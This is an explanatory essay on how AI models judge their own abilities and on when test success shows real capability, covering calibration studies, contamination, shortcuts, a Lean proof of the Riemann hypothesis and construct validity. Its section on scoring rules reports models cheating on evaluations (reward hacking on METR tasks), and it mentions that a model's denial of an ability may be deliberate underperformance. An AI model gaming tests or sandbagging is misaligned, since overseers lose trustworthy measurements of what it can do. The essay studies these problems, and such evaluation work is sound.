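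A written statement of confidence or doubt can change whether a model seeks help, even when the statement has nothing to do with the model's competence. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning, then let it continue and choose between answering alone and calling a tool for help. Across nine open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) and two sets of questions, the statement of doubt typically raised requests for help by about 21 percentage points compared with the statement of confidence. For two larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points. But only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, meaning that the model sought help with questions it got wrong alone or answered alone those it got right. Random changes would have scored about two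 points lower. Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the inserted sentences themselves, so these results don't measure the reliability of the models' own reports.

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models forecast their own success better once they have started a task. Ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults to fix in software projects. Each had up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated its chance of success after every call. Four had hidden reasoning switched on: o1, GPT 5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with reasoning budgets of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text).

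All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was significantly better at the end than at the start for four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on tasks they later solved, which improved their AUROC at first. Their estimates then rose gradually on tasks they later failed, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. The models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

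AUROC during a long task can also be high just because successful and failed attempts differ in length. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that, for small agents on tasks in a simulated household, a rule that assigns more confidence to early steps than to late ones can match or beat a genuine signal.

### Newer models and harder problems

Overconfidence has persisted in 2026 models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on an older version of Terminal-Bench and on an easier benchmark of the same kind. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier benchmark and 15 on Terminal-Bench. The gaps were 22 and 24 points for the much smaller Tmax-9B, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three gave lower estimates on Terminal-Bench, but their success rates fell further.

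On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The predictions may have depended on how easy the task looked and hardly at all on which model would attempt it. A model's judgment of its finished work was not necessarily accurate either. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but later rated 31 of those attempts successful.

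Such estimates matter to mathematicians, who can spend days following a model's confident suggestions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They set aside 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine in nearly three weeks of work.

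The design made some overconfidence likely. A model that selects the most promising problems from a large set tends to pick ones whose chances of success it has overestimated, so the gap might have been smaller on problems that someone else chose. Since no estimate could be below 50%, a success rate of 10% also guaranteed a gap of at least 40 points. But the model's selection was itself a report of which problems it thought it could solve, and that report was badly wrong.

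The ranking was more useful. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved three of the eight problems with estimates in the eighties, compared with two of the 42 with estimates in the fifties. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, and some of the solved problems were closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger. The model did not solve the one problem with an estimate of 90%. It had reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. Khaitan and colleagues found that this was a common pattern, with a plausible first step leading to a high estimate for the whole proof.

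### Training models to assess themselves

Training can improve a model's self-assessment, but it may also change the abilities the model is assessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a question and chooses between solving it and passing it to a stronger system. To establish the right choice, the experimenters had the model try each question five times. Solving counted as the right choice if the model got at least one correct answer in mathematics, or at least three in multiple-choice science, where guesses succeed more often.

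The simplest method, which trained models to copy the right choice, cut their performance on average to a third of its original level in mathematics and a fifth in science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for choosing correctly, left performance intact and usually produced better choices. It raised the mathematics self-assessment score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

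One of the other methods shows why matching the overall success rate isn't enough. It trained Qwen3-4B to copy a stronger model's explanations along with the right choices. The trained model chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions itself and could solve 81.8%, so its overconfidence was close to zero. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, slightly fewer than if it had chosen to solve every question.

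Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not help it do so on unfamiliar subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten fairly small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, but part of the gain may come from a change in method. The experimenters asked the models for a number before training, and read the estimates from the models' internal activity afterwards.

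On questions close to the training data, the new estimates followed accuracy. On questions further from it, they followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model is usually right, but a model that reliably picks the same wrong answer is also consistent. Yax and colleagues found that models gave high estimates for many medical questions that they consistently got wrong. Self-reports that look trustworthy when checked on one set of questions can therefore miss a model's most persistent errors on another.

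### Self-prediction and privileged access

A model could predict its own behaviour accurately without special access to its inner workings. It might rely on the wording of a task and general facts about language models, much as a teacher can often predict a pupil's mark by knowing the pupil and seeing the paper. Researchers use "privileged access" to mean information a system has about itself that an outside observer lacks.

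Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark of questions about a model's own behaviour, such as whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. A model whose answers change only 5% of the time can score 95% by always predicting no change. They therefore subtracted the score of a simple rule like this from the model's score. The resulting skill score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model did no better than the rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

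Stronger models also mispredicted their own behavior in simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. After the experimenters added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the addition would make no difference. On a programming problem, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call a function from a list of common ones, but only one of its five programs did.

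Reinforcement learning improved skill on this benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues tested whether the gains came from privileged access, in which case a trained model should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. This happened for one pair of models on one task, but in another pair the stronger model, Qwen, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. General competence seemed to matter at least as much for predicting a model's behaviour as being that model.

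Some evidence does support relying on self-reports. Betley, Bao and colleagues, in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and found that the models could describe those behaviours without seeing examples of them in the prompt. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, finds that recent models can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and use it to make decisions, though how well they do this depends on the type of knowledge and the format of the question. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a review by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), describes current models as having only "quasi-introspection". For full introspection, it requires that a system be able to simulate its own operations from an adequate description of itself. People don't meet that very high standard either, yet many can accurately report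 some of their abilities, such as whether they can swim.

For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the accuracy of its predictions about its own performance matters more than their source. The source does matter when a task is unfamiliar, because an estimate based on how easy the task looks will be too high if the task is harder than it looks.

### Descriptions of method

A model's description of how it does something can be wrong even when the ability is real. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. It found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one.

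Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add "in its head" without any such guide. Nothing in that process would make the explanation match the computation. The model still added correctly, so its false description is a reason to doubt its reports of its methods, but not its ability to add.

Some descriptions are accurate. When the same model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found an internal step that corresponded to the square root of 64, as its working indicated. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation of which they could find no trace. When the user suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. A reader could find all three pieces of written working equally convincing. The tracing method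 captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, so a calculation may have taken place even if the researchers found no trace of it.

### Denying an ability

A model may deny an ability it has, as well as claim one it lacks. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked 15 models whether they would answer each of about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some of a kind that developers train models to refuse. They then made the requests in separate sessions. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each model also judged whether its own reply counted as an answer, so some of these errors may come from misjudging the reply.

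These predictions are about propensity, but users can easily mistake them for statements about ability. When an assistant replies "I can't help with that", the "can't" may mean it lacks the knowledge or that its developer trained it to decline. A denial may also be deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that could make the model overstate or understate what it knows. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model to say that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress that default. The model declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented name, but claimed that he plays chess when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features. The model can make a similar error without any intervention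 if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. If the "known answer" features are too weakly active, the model could deny knowledge it has.

A false claim of ability and a false denial are not equally easy to correct. If a model claims that it can add, a tester can give it some sums, and a run of wrong answers will cast doubt on the claim. If a model denies that it can add, a reliable run of correct answers refutes the denial. Wrong answers fit the denial, but they might have other causes.

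### Using self-reports in testing

Self-reports are most useful for deciding what to test. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model solved four of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving. Choosing 17 of the 87 problems at random would have produced about two solutions on average. A mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to start with the problems given high estimates, without taking the percentages literally. A model might also suggest tasks that no tester had thought of, and a false suggestion wastes little more than the time spent testing it.

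Testers can also partly correct the percentages. If a model solves 40% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, they can read its next "80%" as 40%. This works only if the new tasks are similar and the model stays the same, and a change of prompt may make the correction inaccurate. The correction also can't improve how the model ranks tasks by its chance of success. Model B in the table above gave every sum the same estimate, so no adjustment could show which two it would get right.

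Once a correction to a system's estimates of its own ability has been tested, the estimates can save work on individual tasks. The self-assessments trained by Yang and colleagues took about 151 tokens per question in one setting, far fewer than generating and comparing several full solutions, and were slightly more accurate. A company could use them to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model. It would still need to check some answers from time to time, especially after customers began asking about something new.

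## When success shows ability and when it has another cause

Checking a model's answers shows how often it succeeds but not why. A model that gets 97 of 100 sums right may be able to add, or it may instead have seen the answers in training, found an accidental pattern in the questions, picked up hints from the person asking, or exploited a fault in the scoring. On a short test, it may have been lucky. Success is stronger evidence of an ability when the model would have been unlikely to succeed without it.

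### The likelihood ratio

The usual measure of this strength is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the success if the system has the ability, divided by its probability if the system lacks it. Bayes' theorem says how the ratio changes the odds of a claim, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the success = odds before the success × likelihood ratio

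A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, and a ratio below 1 makes the ability less likely.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a model can solve arithmetic word problems, and the model then passes a test made of public questions. A model with the ability would have a 0.9 probability of passing, but a model without it would have a 0.85 probability of passing from memory alone. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06, so the pass raises the probability that the model has the ability only to 0.31.

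Now suppose the tester had first changed the names and numbers in the questions. A model with the ability would pass with probability 0.88, slightly lower than before because some of the new numbers might be awkward. Memory would help much less, so a model without the ability would pass with probability 0.20. The ratio of these probabilities is 4.4, and a pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 0.3 to 0.65.

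These figures are invented. They are easier to follow as counts of 1,000 models, of which 300 have the ability:

| | Public questions | Altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models with the ability that pass | 270 | 264 |
| Models without the ability that pass | 595 | 140 |
| Share of passing models that have the ability | 31% | 65% |

Adding more public questions would do little good, because a model that had memorised the whole set would get those right too.

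A model without the ability might pass in several ways, and preventing one leaves the others. Suppose one in five of the models that can't do word problems can always exploit a fault in the scoring. At least 20% of those models will pass however thoroughly the tester rewrites the questions, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.20, or 5. If the probability that a model has the ability was 0.3 before the test, a pass can raise it to at most about 0.68.

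### Chance

Chance is the easiest explanation to quantify. On a test of ten questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets seven or more right about 0.35% of the time, so a model that scores this well in a single run is probably not guessing. But if a company runs 200 versions of a guessing model and publishes the best score, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them gets seven or more. The company can avoid this problem by fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting them all.

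Luck is harder to rule out when tasks are long and expensive, because there are usually few of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a collection of 228 software tasks, and the news site The Decoder reports that only five of them take 16 hours or longer. A model that completes a quarter of such tasks in the long run would have about a 10% chance of completing at least three of the five, which would make it look able to do most of them.

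### Contamination

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 reported software faults that Barkan and colleagues used to test whether models could predict their own success. The faults come from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a fault report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. The projects' own repairs are also public, so a model may have read them in training.

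OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for contamination. GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns about each problem, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone, including the line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have leaked them, OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

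Some of the successes were signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and connected it with the right version of Django, the software being repaired. A skilled programmer who had never seen the repair would be unlikely to guess that name. If such a programmer would guess it once in 50 tries, and a model that remembered the release notes would produce it nine times in ten, then success on this problem would be 45 times as likely with memory as without it.

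The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Most often, the tests rejected working repairs that weren't written in a particular way. Other tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

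If no correct solution written from the description alone could pass the tests for those 82 problems, a model with no memory of the repairs could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a higher score may well reflect better recall rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded more broadly that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software development. That is plausible for the strongest models, but the probes show only that models had seen some of the problems, not how much memory raised their scores. OpenAI audited problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the other 362.

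Writing new questions is the surest protection, though altering old ones takes the least work. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper from Apple, turned questions from a well-known set of school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Every model tested did worse when the numbers changed, and adding one irrelevant clause that looked relevant cut performance by up to 65%. Those models are now old, but in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a misleading statement still threw off GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That result comes from a single school problem, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur, and a misleading statement is a harsher test than changing the numbers.

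### Shortcuts

Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from using shortcuts, which are methods that exploit an accidental pattern in the questions. A shortcut works just as well on secret questions that contain the same pattern.

The standard example comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on an established test of this. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. They wrote pairs where that rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT got fewer than one in five of these right.

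Harding and Sharadin recommend ruling out a rival explanation in this way. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes a more recent search for shortcuts. The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A pre-release version of o3 scored 87.5% on a hundred puzzles that the test's creator had designed to evaluate commercial models.

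Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models a simpler set called ConceptARC, in which each puzzle tests one basic concept, such as inside and outside. They asked for the rule as well as the grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time. Otherwise, their rule either didn't fit the examples or fitted them by using something the puzzle's designer hadn't intended, such as the numbers that stood for colours in the text version. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3's rule ignored orientation but happened to give the right grid. People who got the grid right stated the intended rule about 90% of the time.

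A right answer to one of these puzzles was therefore weaker evidence of grasping the concept when it came from a model than from a person. However, the stated rules are self-reports, and a model can describe schoolbook addition while adding in some other way. Mitchell replies that the stated rules almost always matched the grids, even when the grids were wrong. That is decent evidence that the rules guided the answers, though a model could also have produced the grid another way and then described it. Testing models on new grids where the intended and unintended rules give different answers would settle the matter better than asking models for their rules.

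A model may do worse on altered questions simply because they are harder. Mitchell and Martha Lewis took letter puzzles of the form "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and set them in alphabets with some letters reordered or replaced by symbols. OpenAI's GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse on these than on the originals. People did about equally well on both, which suggests that the new versions required no more skill at analogy. But they might still have required something else that is easy for people and hard for language models, such as keeping track of an unfamiliar alphabet.

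### Cues and help from people

In 1904, many people in Germany believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and could apparently read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans performed just as well when the trainer was away. An investigation that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

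The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907, as Mitchell recounts. Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to tap until the questioner's expression changed. The questioners didn't know their expressions were changing, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress the change.

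Sending the trainer away was a reasonable control, but it removed only one of the people who could give Hans a cue. When the questioner knows the answer, a horse that can add and a horse that reads faces will both tap correctly, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however many correct answers Hans gives. The two explanations predict different results only when the questioner doesn't know the answer.

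A model can reach a correct answer by using cues in the user's replies. Suppose someone asks a model a question with four options, replies "are you sure?" after each wrong answer, and stops after the right one. A model that knows nothing about the subject but switches to a new option whenever the user sounds doubtful will reach the right answer in four tries at most. The user may honestly report that the model worked it out with a little encouragement. A tester can prevent this by writing every message in advance, or by having someone who doesn't know the answer conduct the conversation.

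People often give models more substantial help when using them for research. An expert may choose the problem, reject bad ideas and notice when an approach is promising. The result is then evidence about what the expert and the model can do together. To find out what the model contributed, someone would have to vary the help, for instance by giving the same model to a novice.

### Exploiting the scoring rule

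A model can also improve its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, both of which METR (2026) counts as cheating. This behaviour is also called reward hacking, because training that rewards high scores can teach it.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one person who cheated in the same way.

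By 2026, cheating could determine the result of an evaluation. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended on what it did with the runs in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
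| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task properly, but a model may cheat because cheating is quicker. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems it bypassed. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would suggest discarding them, since the model wasn't trying to do the task, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and partly on the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

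Testers have to find cheating before they can decide how to count it. In one check on an older Claude model, METR compared two detection methods: looking for suspiciously high scores, and having another model read the records of each run. Together they found five cheating runs, but the first method missed two of these and the second missed one. Known rates are therefore best read as minimums, and they are already high for long tasks. METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's report of that name.

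Exploiting a flaw in a scoring program shows an ability, since finding the flaw takes some skill, but it isn't evidence for the ability the test was meant to measure. A security team might still learn more from such a run than from an ordinary success.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Most of these explanations fail when a system produces something new that anyone can check. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

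The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established: Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, matches what mathematicians mean by it; the code compiles; two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement; and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), these criteria correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release, so nobody had chosen them to fit the result.

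The checks make it very unlikely that the proof succeeded by exploiting a scoring rule. A program can pass a badly written set of tests without doing its job, but an invalid proof would have to get past several checkers with different code. Outside mathematicians repeated the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that two independent checkers had accepted the full proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A 76,000-line version, posted five days after the original, also passed all his checks. Even someone who began with a 1% probability that the proof was valid, and allowed a one-in-a-million chance that all the checkers would accept an invalid one,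 should end up about 99.99% sure that it is valid.

Chance can't explain a proof of this length. Nor can simple contamination, because there was no proof to copy. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had been circulating a long draft of a different proof, but it was incomplete and readers soon found problems in it. Claude drew on a great deal of published mathematics, as any mathematician would, but assembling known results into a new proof is part of the ability to prove theorems. Shortcuts aren't a concern either, because even an unexpected way of proving a theorem is a proof, whereas an unexpected way of answering an exam question may avoid the skill the examiner had in mind.

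Another possible cause is help from people. Alpöge didn't know the answer, so he couldn't have given it away by accident as Clever Hans's questioners did, but he did steer the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example is the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument, for which Claude suggested a value that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so the pair also built on recent work by others.

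Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof needed extensive human guidance over months and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. The first claim agrees with Alpöge's account, but the guidance doesn't establish the second, because a success with help doesn't show whether the system would have succeeded without it. Evidence for unaided ability has to come from elsewhere, such as the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released together in October. Torres, summarising a *Quanta Magazine* report, puts the number at 377 and notes that most came from a single prompt, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, counts 706.

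Giving the Riemann hypothesis to a new model can no longer settle the question, because the proof is public and will end up in training data. An experimenter could still give the problem to the version of Claude that Alpöge used, either alone or with other mathematicians, if it had no access to the proof.

The proof also gives little evidence of how often such an attempt succeeds, because the checkers would accept it whether it came from the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. The success rate matters a lot to someone deciding whether to spend a month on another open problem with Claude. It can be low, as when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled only nine of the 87 conjectures in the study by Khaitan and colleagues.

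People also hear more about the problems AI solves than about those it tries and fails to solve, and the solved ones may be the ones that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that this explanation was reasonable for earlier results but not for this one, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch. That is a good reply to the objection that people chose the test after seeing the result, but one success still doesn't show how often AI succeeds.

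### The disputed enzyme discovery

Nobody disputes that Claude did much of the work on the Riemann proof, but in a biology case two months earlier, the question was whether the model had made the discovery at all. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported in October that the new system's function was still unknown.

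Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the team had been sharing that work with Claude. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic's account suggested.

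The resemblance between the two findings does not settle who is right. If the enzyme system is in the databases, two groups looking for such systems could find it independently. A leak or a well-placed human hint would produce the same match. The match is therefore only weak evidence of a leak, though it is stronger evidence the more possible discoveries the databases contained.

Better evidence would come from details that should differ depending on which explanation is true. A copied finding might repeat an arbitrary choice or a mistake from the Copenhagen work that an independent search would be unlikely to reproduce. A complete record of the instructions people gave the agents would show how narrowly those people had directed the search. Anthropic could also repeat the search several times, using a model trained before the Copenhagen team began sharing its results and instructions from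 someone who had never heard of those results. If the agents kept finding the same system, their success could be explained without a leak or a hint.

Testing the enzyme in a laboratory would show that the discovery was real, but not whether the agents could make it unaided. The two questions are easier to confuse in mathematics, because a computer can confirm a result so thoroughly that readers may assume it has also confirmed who deserves the credit.

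### When success is strong evidence

Success is strong evidence of an ability when a system without the ability would very probably have failed. For most tests, that requires four things:

1. The system could not have seen the answers, and the questions include some on which likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.
2. The testers chose the tasks and the number of attempts in advance, and reported every attempt.
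3. Nobody who knew the answer could influence the system during the test, and there is a record of any help it had.
4. Someone checked the results by a method independent of the scoring program, and looked for cheating in the runs that succeeded.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A new solution and a reliable check are enough to show that a particular person and model could solve a particular problem together. Showing that the model could have solved it alone also requires a record of the help it received. Showing what the model will usually do with such problems also requires a fair sample of them, including those it failed to solve.

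When no single test meets all four conditions, several imperfect tests can make up for one another, because likelihood ratios multiply if the tests are independent. In the word-problem example, a pass on the altered questions raised the probability of the ability from 0.3 to 0.65. A second test with the same ratio of 4.4 would raise it to 0.89, but only if, among models without the ability, those that pass the first test are no more likely than the others to pass the second. Two tests that share a faulty scoring program don't meet that requirement, so the second pass may add almost no evidence.

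## From success on a test to the broader ability it is named after

A model can solve the problems on a test and still lack the ability the test is named after. Researchers use GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A typical problem might be to work out how much change someone gets from £20 after buying three sandwiches at £4 each and a drink at £2. The scoring program checks only whether the model's final number is 6. A model that solves 95% of such problems without having seen them before can do school word problems. But people who hear that it "can reason" will expect it to do more, such as plan a journey or spot the flaw in an argument.

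Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, so they need grounds for treating a test score as a measure of reasoning. Construct validity is the strength of those grounds, and there are three main accounts of what the grounds should be.

### Three accounts of construct validity

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that an attribute gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations to other attributes and to things people can observe. A theory of reasoning might predict that good reasoners do well on syllogisms and number sequences, and that reasoning has little to do with knowing capital cities. A test of reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores match these predictions. To check whether GSM8K measures reasoning, a researcher would give many models GSM8K along with tests of syllogisms, number sequences and capital cities. If it does measure reasoning, GSM8K scores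 should rise and fall with scores on syllogisms (convergent validity) and much less with scores on capital cities (discriminant validity). If GSM8K scores tracked both equally well, the test might be measuring something more general, such as model size.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score rather than of the test. On their account, the researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions needed to reach it and looks for evidence on each. A score of 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, supports the conclusion that a model will solve new problems of the same kind, provided the questions are a fair sample and weren't in its training data. Concluding that the model can manage a household budget also requires assuming that real budgets resemble school problems, where someone has already picked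 out the relevant numbers. Concluding that it can reason requires assuming that school problems represent reasoning as a whole, which hardly anyone would defend.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2004, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests are not enough. To establish that GSM8K measures reasoning, someone would have to find whatever in the model does the reasoning and show, for example, that disabling it lowers the score. Anthropic's tracing of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is evidence of roughly this kind, but adding two numbers is a much narrower ability than reasoning.

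### Networks and arguments

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. The causal account requires more than anyone can currently supply, because researchers who look inside models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick and Kane's account avoids that problem but offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means, which researchers must settle before they can say what a reasoning test should contain.

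Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Reasoning is in the middle, alongside abilities such as long-term retrieval and visual processing. Below it are narrow tasks, including number sequences, syllogisms and planning problems. Above it is a general factor that represents the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be good at others. Under this theory, a benchmark of only school word problems leaves out most of reasoning, even if it is well made. Psychologists call this construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben advises drawing up the network before writing any questions, and then testing the narrow tasks.

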